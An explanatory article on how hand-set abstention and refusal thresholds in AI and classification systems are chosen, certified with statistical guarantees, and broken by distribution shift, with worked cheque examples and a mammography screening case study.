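# Hand-set abstention thresholds in deployed AI systems: how they fail and how they are audited and tuned

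## What is an abstention rule, and who sets its threshold?

Anthropic's language model Claude Fable 5.2 runs automated safety checks on every request. When a check flags a request in a restricted area, such as building malware, a less capable model may answer instead, according to Anthropic's support pages.

An abstention rule determines when an automated system declines to answer or act, or hands the case on. Such rules matter most where a confident mistake would have serious consequences. Rabanser (2025), in *Uncertainty-Driven Reliability*, gives the examples of a driverless car that slows down or stops in dense fog and a diagnostic model that passes an unclear tumour to a radiologist.

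Most abstention rules compare a score with a threshold. A trained model gives each input a *score*, such as its confidence in its own answer or its estimate of how dangerous a request is. The system's behaviour changes at a particular score, called the *threshold* (also a cut-off or operating point). A rule is *hand-set* if people fixed the threshold and it does not change with the data. In a *learned* rule, training produces the decision to abstain.

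### A worked example

Suppose a bank's program reads the handwritten amounts on cheques and gives each reading a confidence score between 0 and 1. The bank's engineers set the threshold at 0.80. The program books any reading at or above the threshold and sends every other cheque to a clerk. Here are ten invented cheques, in order of score.

| Cheque | Score | Program's reading | What happens | Result |
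|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.99 | right | booked | correct |
| 2 | 0.97 | right | booked | correct |
| 3 | 0.95 | right | booked | correct |
| 4 | 0.92 | wrong | booked | missed refusal |
| 5 | 0.88 | right | booked | correct |
| 6 | 0.83 | right | booked | correct |
| 7 | 0.76 | right | sent to clerk | false refusal |
| 8 | 0.71 | wrong | sent to clerk | justified refusal |
| 9 | 0.64 | right | sent to clerk | false refusal |
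| 10 | 0.52 | wrong | sent to clerk | justified refusal |

*Coverage* is the share of inputs on which the system does not abstain, here six in ten, or 60%. *Selective risk* is the error rate on those inputs, here one in six, or about 17%. Cheque 4 is a *missed refusal*, a case on which the system acted but should have abstained. Cheques 7 and 9 are *false refusals*, because the clerk spends time on amounts that the program had read correctly. The clerk is the *fallback*, whatever happens after the system abstains. The fallback can also be a weaker model or a stopped vehicle. Some systems offer none. For example, Anthropic blocks certain requests, including attempts to extract the model's reasoning.

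Moving the threshold exchanges one kind of mistake for the other. At 0.94 the program books only three cheques, all of them correctly, and the selective risk drops to zero. The clerk now handles seven cheques, four of them needlessly. If the program never abstains, coverage is 100% and the error rate is 30%.

Higher coverage usually brings higher risk (Varshney, Mishra and Baral, 2022, *Investigating Selective Prediction Approaches Across Several Tasks*), but risk does not have to rise every time the threshold is lowered. Lowering the threshold from 0.70 to 0.60 adds only cheque 9, which the program read correctly, so the selective risk falls from 25% to 22%. A risk-coverage curve plots risk against coverage at every possible threshold, and whoever sets the threshold picks one point on it. Geifman and El-Yaniv (2017), in *Selective Classification for Deep Neural Networks*, treat this curve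 as the full description of how such a system performs.

When a system reads cheques, the true amount shows which refusals were mistakes. When a system scores requests for danger, someone has to define a harmful request before anyone can call a refusal false. In Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards*, a false positive is a check that fires on content the company considers out of scope, and a false negative is in-scope content that the check misses. These correspond to false and missed refusals, as judged by the company's own definition of scope.

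### Four kinds of hand-set rule

The simplest hand-set rule is a cut-off on a score. The system abstains when a confidence score is too low or a danger score is too high. For a model that chooses among several answers, a common confidence score is the highest probability it assigns to any answer. Varshney and colleagues call this score MaxProb and treat it as the simplest baseline. Engineers sometimes set a danger cut-off below their best guess of where harm begins, so that fewer harmful requests get through. The rule then deliberately blocks a band of probably harmless inputs, called its *safety margin*. Anthropic's *Fable 5 fallback billing guide* called that model's launch safeguards "deliberately conservative" and warned that benign technical work would sometimes trigger them.

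An input-quality gate rejects unsuitable inputs before the model produces an answer, such as a photograph that is too dark or a sensor reading outside the sensor's physical range. Hendrickx, Perini and colleagues (2021), in *Machine Learning with a Reject Option*, call the general design a separated rejector, meaning a filter that decides whether an input reaches the model. Engineers can add one to an existing model without retraining it. The filter saves computation and gives a clear reason for each refusal.

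A gate is limited because it has no information about the model's errors. Hendrickx and colleagues distinguish two reasons for abstaining, which they call novelty and ambiguity. A novel input is unlike anything in the training data, perhaps because a sensor has broken. An ambiguous input can look ordinary, but the available evidence does not settle the answer, and more training data of the same sort may not help. A gate can catch a blurred photograph of a mole, but it lets through a sharp photograph of a mole that could be benign or malignant. Catching the sharp photograph requires a score that depends on the model's output.

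A list of blocked words or topics may involve no score. In the simplest version, the system refuses any message that contains a listed word, so the threshold is in effect a single match. This rule is easy to inspect but ignores context, so it treats a nurse asking about a safe dose the same as a person planning a poisoning if both name the same drug. Topics are harder to block than words because they have no fixed spelling. A system that blocks a topic generally needs a trained classifier (a model that sorts inputs into categories) to identify requests about it, which means using a score and a cut-off again.

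The remaining kind is a condition that makes the system stop or ask a person. It often concerns the stakes or the circumstances, and may not involve the model's confidence at all. A company could require its software agent to ask before making any payment above a fixed sum, however high the agent's confidence score. The limit can also be a count. Rabanser describes systems that use a technique called conformal prediction to return a set of candidate answers that contains the right answer at a chosen rate. Practitioners can fix a maximum size for the set, and the system treats any larger set as uninformative and defers.

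### What training produces and what people decide

A hand-set rule usually has a learned part. In the cheque example, training produced the scores, and people chose the cut-off, the scope (which cheques go to the program) and the fallback. Improving the model changes the scores but not those choices.

Different parties may make these choices. A model's developer may set the threshold and the blocked topics, while the business that builds on the model decides what happens next. For example, Anthropic told customers who use Fable 5 through its API to configure the fallback themselves. A user of the finished product may have no way to tell whose decision caused a refusal.

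*Reject Mechanisms for Massively Parallel Neural Network Character Recognition Systems*, by Garris and Wilson of the US National Institute of Standards and Technology, compares two ways of rejecting doubtful characters in hand-printed text. One is a simple hand-set threshold on the strongest output of the network that classifies the characters. The other is a learned rule, in which a second neural network, trained on all of the first network's outputs, accepts or rejects each classification.

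Training can go further and combine prediction and rejection in a single model, which Hendrickx and colleagues call an integrated rejector. Abstaining is one of the model's possible outputs, alongside the ordinary answers. Predicting and rejecting influence each other during training, which can improve both but makes it impossible to separate their effects afterwards. Engineers also have no separate cut-off to inspect and question.

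People still supply numbers to learned systems. SelectiveNet, one of the methods Rabanser reviews, trains the predictor and the selector together towards a level of coverage that its designers specify beforehand. In Geifman and El-Yaniv's method, a person specifies the highest acceptable selective risk and how certain the guarantee must be, and an algorithm uses a labelled sample to find a cut-off for accepting inputs that meets those requirements. If engineers then freeze that cut-off, it behaves like a hand-set one, because it stays the same when the inputs change.

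### Thresholds that send cases to people

Some abstention thresholds do not look like refusals. For example, a program might score medical scans for signs of cancer. Scans above the cut-off go to a radiologist, who may recall the patient for more tests, and scans below it count as clear with no human reading. As with the cheques, the program decides the cases on one side of the threshold and leaves the rest to a person.

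In an invented example, the program clears 900 of 1,000 scans and refers the other 100 to the radiologist. Two of the cleared scans and six of the referred scans show cancer. Coverage is 90%, the share of scans that the program settles alone. The two cleared scans that show cancer are missed refusals, and the 94 referred scans that don't are false refusals.

The selective risk is two in 900, or about 0.2%, but the program has cleared two of the eight patients with cancer. When a condition is rare, the error rate among accepted cases can be low even if the program misses a large share of the patients it is meant to find, so selective risk alone is a poor guide to where this threshold should lie. The two kinds of error also differ in severity, and Rabanser notes that in healthcare a failure to detect disease is often much worse than an unnecessary follow-up test.

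### Calibration, ranking and distribution shift

A threshold can only work as well as the score it is applied to, and a score can be good at either calibration or ranking but bad at the other. *Calibration* is how closely the system's stated confidence matches how often it is right. If a model is well calibrated, about nine in ten of the answers it gives with 0.9 confidence are correct. *Ranking* is how well the score places correct answers above wrong ones, whatever its absolute values.

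Suppose that a second cheque program also reads seven amounts out of ten correctly. It gives the seven correct readings scores between 0.96 and 0.99, and the three wrong readings scores between 0.90 and 0.94. Its ranking is perfect, but its calibration is bad because its average confidence is well over 90% and its accuracy is 70%. If engineers choose a threshold of 0.80 because "80% sure" sounds prudent, the program never abstains, and three cheques in ten go through wrong. A threshold of 0.95 would send only those three cheques to the clerk.

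If a program gave every cheque a score of 0.70 and read 70% of them correctly, it would be perfectly calibrated on those cheques, but no threshold could separate its correct readings from its wrong ones.

Engineers can repair calibration after training by stretching or squeezing the score scale. Rabanser shows that this has limited value for abstention, because a correction that keeps the scores in the same order cannot repair a ranking error. The correction changes what a score of 0.80 means, so a threshold chosen at face value may start to work properly, but the available combinations of coverage and risk stay the same. An engineer who sets the threshold by measuring errors on real cases therefore needs scores that rank cases well, whether or not they are calibrated.

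Both properties hold only for the data used to measure them. *Distribution shift* is a difference between the data used to build or tune a system and the data it receives in use. For example, the bank might start to accept cheques from a country where people write the digit 7 with a bar through it. The threshold would still be 0.80, but the error rate at that score might change. Rabanser warns that under such a shift, a system may abstain too often or accept inputs that it has no basis for judging.

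### Origin of the reject option

The field began with a problem close to the cheque example. In the 1950s C. K. Chow, an engineer at the Burroughs Corporation, worked on machines that read characters printed in magnetic ink on business documents. Chow's two central papers appeared in 1957 and 1970, and Agrawala (1977) reprinted both in *Machine Recognition of Patterns*.

Chow's 1957 paper, *An Optimum Character Recognition System Using Decision Functions*, describes a machine that has a separate channel for each possible character and picks the channel with the strongest output. Worn printing or electrical noise can give two channels nearly equal outputs, so Chow added a safeguard that uses what would now be called a hand-set threshold: the machine rejects the character whenever the second-highest output exceeds "some preassigned fraction" of the highest.

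Chow then derived a better system. The designer assigns every outcome a penalty in advance, penalizing a misreading more than a rejection and a rejection more than a correct reading. The machine calculates the expected penalty of each possible decision, including rejection, and chooses the decision with the lowest. This requires knowing how printing and noise distort each character, and Chow conceded that realistic estimates of the noise were not easy to obtain.

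*On Optimum Recognition Error and Reject Tradeoff* (1970), by Chow, who was then at IBM, expressed the rule as a single rejection threshold on the probability of the most likely character. Rejected characters went to a fallback, such as a second scan or manual inspection. Chow observed that rejections usually outnumber the errors they prevent, because some rejected characters would have been read correctly.

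The same paper shows that, in an optimum system, the error rate follows from the rejection rates at different thresholds, so an operator can calculate it without finding any errors. This works only if the probabilities are correct. Keinosuke Fukunaga and David Kessell tested the idea in a 1972 paper that Agrawala also reprinted. When they estimated the probability distributions from samples, the calculated error was lower than the actual error.

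El-Yaniv and Wiener wrote about the subject under the name "selective classification" in 2010, and Geifman and El-Yaniv applied the framework to deep neural networks in 2017. Other names for the same basic idea are "selective prediction", "learning with abstention" and "prediction with a reject option".

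## How do engineers choose the threshold?

Chow's reject rule turns the choice of threshold into a comparison of costs. Suppose that a program's answer has probability *p* of being right. If the program answers, the expected cost is (1 − *p*) times the cost of an error. If it abstains, the cost is one human review, whether or not the answer would have been right. Answering is cheaper when

(1 − *p*) × cost of an error < cost of abstaining,

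and rearranging this gives Chow's rule:

answer only if *p* > 1 − (cost of abstaining ÷ cost of an error).

If the bank pays £1 for a clerk to check a cheque and £50 to correct a misread one, the threshold is 1 − 1/50 = 0.98. When the program is 97% sure of a reading, accepting it carries an expected loss of £1.50, which is more than the cost of a check, so the clerk should check it. At 99%, the expected loss is 50p, so the program should accept the reading. If the cost of a check rises to £2, the threshold falls to 1 − 2/50 = 0.96, and the program should accept both readings.

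The cost of abstaining includes the cost of any errors that follow. If clerks misread one cheque in 100, their errors add an expected 50p to the £1 cost of each review, and the threshold drops from 0.98 to 0.97.

The formula also gives the cost ratio that a chosen threshold implies. A threshold of 0.80 is right only if an error costs five times as much as a review, so an engineer who picks 0.80 because it sounds prudent has assumed that ratio without stating it.

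### What Chow's rule assumes

Chow's rule assumes calibrated probabilities. Brom and Weigang (2026) prove in *Confidence Is Not a Promise* that if a model's confidence in its top answer is calibrated, Chow's threshold gives the lowest expected cost of any rule that uses that confidence alone. They also measured what happens when the confidence is not calibrated, using two models. Jev is a commercial model that chooses among options supplied by the caller and returns a probability for each, and Laya is a similar model with public weights. The models had to identify what a user was asking for, with five options per request.

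If an error is treated as equal to ten human reviews, the threshold is 0.90. On Portuguese requests, the combined loss from errors and reviews was about a quarter of a review per request for Jev, which was well calibrated. It was 0.99 for the multilingual version of Laya, which was overconfident, so using that model was barely better than sending every request to a person. Rescaling Laya's scores reduced the loss to 0.79. When an error was treated as equal to 100 reviews, Laya without rescaling had a loss of 3.04 reviews per request, three times the loss from sending every request to a person.

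Calibration matters most near the threshold. *Classification with Rejection Based on Cost-sensitive Classification* (2020) points out that if the penalty for abstaining is 0.2 times the penalty for an error, it is enough to know whether *p* is above 0.8. Values of 0.88 and 0.96 lead to the same decision. When errors are penalized far more heavily than abstentions, the threshold is close to 1, and a correction that works on average may not work there.

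The rule also assumes the costs are known and constant. Geifman and El-Yaniv, in *Selective Classification for Deep Neural Networks*, doubt that engineers can state meaningful costs in many applications, and give the example of an autopilot that disengages. Costs can also vary between cases. A misread cheque for £10,000 does more damage than one for £10, and a review costs more when the clerks already have a backlog. Brom and Weigang note that engineers can set a separate threshold for each kind of answer, but they have fewer cases for tuning each one.

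Finally, the rule assumes that the data stay the same, because a change can alter how often a score of 0.98 is right.

### Reading a threshold off the risk-coverage curve

An organization that cannot assign a monetary value to errors can instead set a target for the error rate or for the amount of human review. Both methods use the risk-coverage curve. To draw it, engineers run the model on a sample of cases with known answers and sort the cases by score. They then move the threshold down one case at a time, recording the coverage and selective risk at each step.

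To meet a target error rate, engineers find the highest coverage at which the error rate is still within the target, and use the score at that point as the threshold. This can be coarse, as with the ten cheques in the earlier example. A target of 5% requires a threshold above 0.92, because accepting the fourth cheque, which is wrong, raises the error rate to 25%.

When the number of reviewers is fixed, engineers start from coverage. Suppose a company receives 10,000 requests a day and its staff can review 800. The system must settle the other 92% itself, so the threshold is the score that 8% of requests fall below. Engineers can find it from the scores alone, without knowing the correct answers, so a company can set such a threshold without measuring the system's error rate. *Abstaining Classification When Error Costs are Unequal and Unknown* (2018) proposes a method of this type, which sets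 thresholds from limits on the rejection rate when nobody can state the costs of errors.

A threshold based on capacity still implies a cost for each error relative to a review. *Cost of postselection in decision theory* (2015) restates Chow's result that, under the optimal rule, the rate at which errors fall as rejections rise equals the rejection threshold, defined as the highest acceptable chance of error. If the company's 8% cut-off falls at a calibrated score of 0.90, the system would be wrong on one in ten borderline requests, so ten more reviews would prevent about one error. Hiring another reviewer pays off if an error costs more than ten reviews.

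Brom and Weigang suggest comparing any two thresholds in a similar way, by dividing the extra reviews by the errors avoided. Raising the cheque threshold from 0.80 to 0.94 adds three reviews and prevents one error, so the change is worthwhile if an error costs more than three reviews.

They also warn against choosing the threshold that maximizes F1, a common summary of classifier performance, because F1 weights false and missed refusals almost equally. For Jev on Portuguese requests, that threshold accepted 97% of 1,000 cases, including 39 errors, and sent only 14 correct answers to review.

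The shape of the curve depends on the model and its score. Geifman and El-Yaniv compared two scores for the same image classifier. One was MaxProb, the network's highest class probability. The other came from running the network repeatedly with random parts switched off and measuring how much its output varied. At 60% coverage, the error rate was 10% with MaxProb and more than 20% with the other score.

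*What Does It Take to Build a Performant Selective Classifier?* (Rabanser and Papernot, 2025) compares real accuracy-coverage curves with an ideal one, in which every correct answer ranks above every wrong one. A model that is right 70% of the time could then answer 70% of cases without error. At 80% coverage, its best possible accuracy would be 0.70/0.80, or 87.5%. The cheque program is 75% accurate at that coverage.

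Brom and Weigang prove that, even with a perfect score, the information in the input limits accuracy among accepted cases. If a smudged digit could equally be a 1 or a 7, no threshold makes the reading reliable, but a program that also read the amount written in words might determine which it is.

### How much tuning data a threshold needs

A curve drawn from a sample is only an estimate. Suppose the program accepts 300 cheques in a test and reads them all correctly. If its true error rate were *r*, the chance of this result would be (1 − *r*)³⁰⁰, which falls to 5% when *r* is about 1%. So, at 95% confidence, the true error rate could still be as high as about 1%. A single error among the 300 would raise this limit to about 1.6%.

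Only accepted cases count toward the sample, so if the program accepts 60% of cheques, the bank must label 500 to get 300 accepted ones. For a closely related Bayesian test, Brom and Weigang calculate that promising 95% accuracy requires at least 58 accepted cases with no errors, while 99% requires 298 and 99.5% requires 597.

The simplest way to choose a threshold ignores this uncertainty and takes the lowest one at which the observed error rate meets the target. Because this rule stops as soon as the estimate reaches the target, the true error rate is likely to be close to the target, with a roughly even chance of exceeding it. Brom and Weigang tested the rule by drawing thousands of tuning samples from a fixed set of cases and checking each chosen threshold against the full set. In 147 of 190 such evaluations, the rule missed its target in clearly more than 5% of the samples. In their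 main comparison, it missed in 39% to 53% of the samples when the target was hard to meet.

### Selection with guaranteed risk

Several methods choose a threshold with an allowance for bad luck in the sample. Geifman and El-Yaniv call theirs *selection with guaranteed risk*. Given a target error rate and a permitted probability of failure, δ, it proceeds as follows:

1. Sort the labelled cases by score and try a threshold in the middle.
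2. Count the errors among the accepted cases, and use the binomial distribution to calculate an upper limit for the true error rate.
3. If the limit is below the target, lower the threshold to accept more cases. Otherwise, raise it.
4. Keep halving the remaining range until one threshold is left.

A sample of 5,000 cases takes 13 rounds. Each round is another chance to be misled by a lucky sample, so the procedure divides δ equally among the rounds and uses a stricter limit in each.

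The selective risk is guaranteed, with probability at least 1 − δ, to be no higher than the calculated limit. This probability is over random draws of the tuning sample. If many banks each drew their own sample and used δ = 0.05, at most about one in 20 would end up with a threshold whose error rate exceeded its limit, and no bank could tell from its own sample whether it was one of them.

Geifman and El-Yaniv tested the procedure on ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs, with δ = 0.001. They used about 25,000 photographs for tuning and a similar number for testing. These are the results for a network called ResNet-50:

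| Target error rate | Error rate in the test | Coverage in the test |
|---|---|---|
| 2% | 1.6% | 26% |
| 5% | 4.7% | 49% |
| 10% | 9.9% | 65% |
| 15% | 14.8% | 77% |
| 20% | 19.6% | 87% |
| 25% | 24.5% | 96% |

The procedure met every target, but lowering the target from 10% to 5% reduced coverage by 16 percentage points, and lowering it from 5% to 2% reduced coverage by another 23.

### Learn then Test

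Angelopoulos, Bates and colleagues (2021), in *Learn then Test*, treat each possible threshold as a hypothesis to test. For abstention, the method works like this:

1. List the candidate thresholds before looking at the tuning data.
2. For each candidate, suppose that its selective risk is above the target. Calculate how likely it would then be to see as few errors as the sample contains. This is the candidate's p-value.
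3. Start with the strictest threshold and work down, certifying each candidate whose p-value is at most δ. Stop at the first failure.
4. Use the lowest certified threshold.

Suppose the target error rate is 5%, δ is 5%, and a candidate threshold accepts 100 tuning cases. If one is wrong, the p-value is 3.7% and the candidate passes. If two are wrong, the p-value is 11.8% and the candidate fails, even though the observed error rate of 2% is well below the target.

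As in Geifman and El-Yaniv's method, the guarantee is that the selective risk is within the target with probability at least 1 − δ over the tuning sample. Learn then Test does not have to divide δ among the candidate thresholds when it tests them in a fixed order. It can certify a bad threshold only if it wrongly passes the first bad one it reaches, and the chance of that is at most δ.

The method can also set several thresholds together to control several error rates. In one experiment, Angelopoulos and colleagues limited both the share of ordinary images that a system rejected as unfamiliar and the error rate among the images it accepted.

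Stopping at the first threshold that fails can be a problem with small samples, because the strictest thresholds accept very few cases. *SHIFT-JEV* (Saeed, Kumar and colleagues, 2026) used Learn then Test to set thresholds for language models that choose among fixed options. With 60 to 350 accepted tuning cases and δ = 0.1, the method could certify a 5% target only if the observed error rate was below about 2–3%. In four of six runs, no candidate qualified. In another, the strictest candidate failed and ended the search, although later ones would have passed. Brom and Weigang avoid part of this problem by skipping thresholds that accept too few cases to pass even with no errors.

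Guarantees reduce coverage, sometimes severely. Brom and Weigang compared the methods on Jev, with a target of 99% accuracy on Portuguese requests and 1,000 tuning cases:

| Method | Tuning samples that led to a missed target | Requests decided per 1,000 |
|---|---|---|
| Observed error rate only | 38.6% | 848 |
| Learn then Test | 1.4% | 338 |
| Selection with guaranteed risk | 0.2% | 156 |

With a target of 95%, close to Jev's accuracy on all requests, the three methods decided 993, 974 and 962 requests per 1,000. A guarantee requires few abstentions when the model almost meets the target without abstaining.

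### Conformal risk control and conformal abstention

Angelopoulos, Bates and colleagues (2022), in *Conformal Risk Control*, offer a guarantee about the average. Engineers define a loss for each case, such as 1 for a harmful mistake and 0 otherwise. The method then picks the least strict threshold at which

(total loss on the *n* tuning cases + 1) ÷ (*n* + 1) ≤ target.

The added 1 stands for the next case, which the method assumes will have the worst possible loss. For example, with 499 tuning cases and a target of 5%, the threshold can allow at most 24 mistakes, because (24 + 1)/500 is exactly 5%.

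The guarantee is that the loss on the next case will be within the target on average, across both the tuning samples engineers might have drawn and the new cases that might arrive. It does not limit how often a particular tuning sample produces a bad threshold. A company that tunes once and uses the threshold for a year may care more about that limit, which Learn then Test provides.

Conformal risk control also requires a loss that never rises as the rule becomes stricter. Selective risk does not meet this condition, as the cheque example showed. Angelopoulos and colleagues show that without it, the expected loss can come arbitrarily close to its maximum, whatever the target.

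Conformal abstention for language models avoids this problem by measuring a different error. *Aligning Model Properties via Conformal Risk Control* (2024) defines the loss as 1 if the model answers and is wrong, and 0 if it abstains or is right. A stricter threshold can remove such errors but never add them. The guarantee therefore covers wrong answers as a share of all questions, including those the model declined. If a model answers 40% of questions and gives wrong answers to 4% of all questions, it meets a 5% target even though one in ten of its answers is wrong.

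*Mitigating LLM Hallucinations via Conformal Abstention* (2024) applies conformal thresholds to open-ended questions. The system samples several answers to the same question and has the language model rate their similarity. Strong agreement gives a high score, and the system abstains if the score is below the threshold. Tuning also requires deciding whether a free-text answer matches the reference answer. This introduces a second threshold, on similarity, and the paper gives a conformal method for setting it too.

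In experiments on question-answering datasets, the method kept the rate of false answers within its bound. On a dataset with long answers, it abstained much less than methods based on the model's word probabilities, and on one with short answers, it performed about the same.

Two papers from 2026 extend conformal risk control to losses that can rise and fall as the threshold changes. One of them, *Conformal Risk Control under Non-Monotone Losses*, shows that when engineers choose among *m* candidate thresholds using *n* tuning cases, the risk exceeds its target by an amount on the order of √(log *m*/*n*). More tuning cases shrink this excess, and more candidate thresholds increase it only slowly.

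*Conformal Risk Control for Non-Monotonic Losses* (Angelopoulos, 2026) covers selective risk, the error rate on the cases a system answers. The amount by which this risk can exceed its target depends on how much the chosen threshold moves when one tuning case is removed, which engineers can estimate by resampling. In a test on ImageNet with 1,000 tuning cases and a 90% accuracy target, the estimated correction was 0.006. Accuracy was just below 90% without the correction and slightly above 90% with it. Learn then Test, another method for setting thresholds, was more cautious and its results varied more.

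| Method | What it limits | Form of the guarantee |
|---|---|---|
| Selection with guaranteed risk | errors among answered cases | holds with probability at least 1 − δ over tuning samples |
| Learn then Test | errors among answered cases, or other chosen risks | holds with probability at least 1 − δ over tuning samples |
| Conformal risk control | a loss that never rises as the rule gets stricter | holds on average over tuning samples and new cases |
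| Conformal abstention | wrong answers among all questions | holds on average over tuning samples and new cases |

### The condition behind every guarantee

All four methods need tuning data that are *exchangeable* with the data in use, meaning that every ordering of the tuning and new cases together is equally likely. In their original form, Geifman and El-Yaniv's procedure and Learn then Test make the slightly stronger assumption that every case is drawn independently from the same source. A bank that tunes on cheques from its city branches has no guarantee for its rural ones, nor does a company that leaves out the cases its staff found too hard to label.

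Using the same data to propose and certify thresholds can also weaken a guarantee. Saeed and colleagues used half of their labelled cases to build the score and propose thresholds, and the other half only to certify them. Brom and Weigang took the candidate thresholds from the tuning sample. They describe this as common practice but acknowledge that it makes the Learn then Test guarantee approximate. The method still passed in all 190 of their resampling evaluations. On newly collected requests, however, it and the other methods with a safety allowance achieved the promised performance in four of six cases and fell short in two.

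### How thresholds are set in practice

These experiments used research datasets, so they don't show how often companies apply such methods, but they document some of what suppliers provide. For example, the open teaching material that accompanies Laya includes a threshold rule based on a lower bound on accuracy, which gives developers who follow it some protection against a sample that happens to make the system look more accurate than it is.

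Jev's documentation gives developers less guidance on the highest probabilities. The vendor, TypeSafe, writes that outcomes with a probability of 1.0 "should occur 100% of the time", but notes that this describes groups of predictions and does not guarantee any single answer. In Brom and Weigang's Portuguese test, 724 of the 728 answers with a probability of 1.0 were right. Jev rounds its probabilities to two decimals, so all 728 answers have the same score and no threshold can separate the four wrong ones from the rest.

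Suppliers also use the word "confidence" for different quantities. Laya returns two, one of which is the probability of the top option. Jev rescales this probability according to the number of options, so a threshold of 0.80 on Jev's confidence requires a top probability of 0.90 for a yes-or-no question but 0.84 for a question with five options. A developer who copies a threshold from Laya to Jev, or uses the same Jev threshold for every type of question, unintentionally changes the top probability required for an answer.

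A threshold of 0.5, the usual cutoff for turning a probability into a yes or no, is rarely suitable for abstention. Under Chow's rule, it is right only if an error is exactly twice as bad as sending the case for review. On a yes-or-no question, the system would never abstain, because the likelier answer always has a probability of at least 0.5.

Methods with guarantees also contain conventional numbers. One is δ, the permitted chance of ending up with a bad threshold, which whoever runs the procedure has to choose. Angelopoulos and colleagues suggest 10% as a representative value in *Learn then Test*, while Geifman and El-Yaniv used 0.1% in their experiments, one hundredth of that.

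## Why does a fixed threshold fail when the data change?

The methods in the previous section fit a threshold to a sample of past cases. If new cases differ from that sample, the fixed threshold's guarantee no longer applies. *False Sense of Safety in Selective Signal Classification* (2026) tests certified thresholds on recorded signals. When the data shifted between groups, error rates exceeded the certified limits. A controlled comparison traced the excess to the broken assumption of exchangeable data, not to the procedures that set the thresholds.

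Whether a new number would fix the problem depends on what has changed:

| What has changed | Effect at the old threshold | What can repair it |
|---|---|---|
| The scores have moved up or down but still rank cases well | The system abstains far more or far less often | A new threshold |
| The condition has become rarer or more common | The same score corresponds to a different probability | Corrected probabilities |
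| Wrong answers now score as high as right ones | Confident errors get through | A better score, because no threshold separates the two |

### Scores drift but the ranking survives

Suppose the bank in the cheque example buys a scanner that produces fainter images, and every confidence score falls by 0.10. At the old threshold of 0.80, the program books four cheques instead of six. The clerk has more work, and the error rate among booked cheques rises from 17% to 25% because the misread cheque 4 is still among them. The order of the cheques has not changed, so the bank can fully recover its old performance by lowering the threshold to 0.70, where the program books the same six cheques as before.

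If the scanner had raised the scores instead, the clerk would have received fewer cheques and the program would have booked more misread ones. Staff are less likely to investigate this kind of drift because a shorter queue looks like an improvement.

In a real example from north-east Scotland, researchers in Aberdeen ran a commercial program called Mia on mammograms from National Health Service breast screening between April 2016 and March 2019. After exclusions they had 55,916 screens, mostly of women aged 50 to 70. Screening had found cancer in 450 of the women. Mia gives each screen a score between 0 and 1, and its vendor, Kheiron Medical Technologies, had preset a cut-off of 0.1117. Mia would recall a woman for more tests if her score was at or above the cut-off. As in the earlier example of cancer scans, a recall counts as an abstention.

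Mia ranked the screens well. Its AUC was 0.95, which means it would score a randomly chosen woman with cancer higher than a randomly chosen woman without it about 95% of the time. But at the preset cut-off, it would have recalled 47.7% of the women, while the human readers had recalled 5.0%. Screening had found cancer in only 1.6% of the women Mia would have recalled.

Kheiron had trained and tested Mia on images from several manufacturers' machines, including Hologic's, but nobody had evaluated it on the Hologic model used in Aberdeen. The researchers gave Kheiron a sample of 16,204 screens, which the company used to calculate a new cut-off of 0.2938 for the site.

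A second problem with this cut-off was that Mia's recall rate jumped partway through the study, on a different date for each of four X-ray machines. Information stored with the images showed that each jump coincided with an upgrade of the machine's software. Mia's monthly recall rate was between 8.3% and 13.2% before the upgrades and between 23.8% and 38.6% afterwards.

Mia did not change during the study. A change in the women's health is also unlikely to explain the jumps, because they followed the upgrade dates and the human readers had no similar jumps. The first reader's monthly recall rate was 3.8–6.9% before the upgrades and 2.5–7.9% after. The upgrade included several image enhancements, which did not harm the readers' performance but evidently raised Mia's scores.

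The vendor then supplied two cut-offs, 0.2712 for images from the old software and 0.4319 for images from the new. The researchers tested them on the 45,444 screens that the vendor had not used for tuning, which included 303 cancers found by screening:

| | Preset cut-off | Cut-off for each software version | First human reader |
|---|---|---|---|
| Women recalled | 48.3% | 13.0% | 5.4% |
| Cancers flagged (sensitivity) | 298 (98.3%) | 277 (91.4%) | 261 (86.1%) |
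| Women without a screen-detected cancer who were cleared | 52.1% | 87.6% | 95.2% |

The new cut-offs would have spared about 16,000 women a recall, but Mia would have missed 21 more cancers. That is roughly 760 fewer recalls for each additional missed cancer, so the change is worthwhile only if missing a cancer is less than about 760 times as bad as an unnecessary recall. The comparison assumes that Mia works alone, but the vendor recommends combining it with a human reader, who might catch some of the cancers it misses. Even at 13.0%, Mia's recall rate was above the 9% that British screening standards allow for two readers working together.

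The sensitivity figures count only cancers that the screening programme found at the time. Another 138 women in the test set were diagnosed with cancer between screening rounds. With the new cut-offs, Mia would have flagged 47 of them.

The study has several limits. It was retrospective, so no woman's care depended on Mia's scores. It covered one product at one centre, where most patients were white. The vendor supplied the thresholds, although university data scientists evaluated them separately. Cancers were scarce after the upgrade, so the researchers gave the vendor 35 extra cancer cases to make the new cut-off less sensitive to chance. Only 66 of the 450 cancers came from upgraded machines, so the overall AUC of 0.95 is weaker evidence of how well Mia ranked images taken after the upgrade. Because the tuning and test screens came from the same three years, the study can't show how long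 the new cut-offs would have lasted.

### A change in prevalence changes what a score means

*Prevalence* is the share of cases that have the condition the system is looking for, such as a disease or fraud. Alexandari, Kundaje and Shrikumar (2018) study changes in prevalence in *A General Framework for Abstention Under Label Shift*. In label shift, the proportion of patients who are ill changes, for example, but ill patients have the same symptoms as before and healthy patients still resemble earlier healthy patients.

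Under this assumption, Bayes' rule gives the correction. It is simplest in odds, where a probability *p* corresponds to odds of *p*/(1 − *p*):

new odds = old odds × (odds of the condition at the new prevalence ÷ odds of the condition at the old prevalence).

Suppose developers tuned a system on data in which half the patients were ill, and it gives a patient a calibrated score of 95%. At the hospital that uses the system, 5% of patients are ill.

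1. A score of 95% corresponds to odds of 0.95/0.05, or 19 to 1.
2. At the old prevalence of 50%, the odds of illness are 1 to 1.
3. At the new prevalence of 5%, they are 0.05/0.95, or 1 to 19.
4. The new odds are 19 × 1/19, or 1 to 1, which is a probability of 50%.

Counting patients gives the same answer. Suppose that 19% of ill patients and 1% of healthy patients receive this score. Among 1,000 ill and 1,000 healthy patients, 190 ill and 10 healthy patients receive it, so 95% of patients with this score are ill. Among 100 ill and 1,900 healthy patients, 19 ill and 19 healthy patients receive it, so only half of those with the score are ill.

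The same score of 95% falls further as the condition becomes rarer:

| Prevalence where the system is used | Actual probability behind a score of 95% |
|---|---|
| 50% | 95% |
| 20% | 83% |
| 10% | 68% |
| 5% | 50% |
| 1% | 16% |

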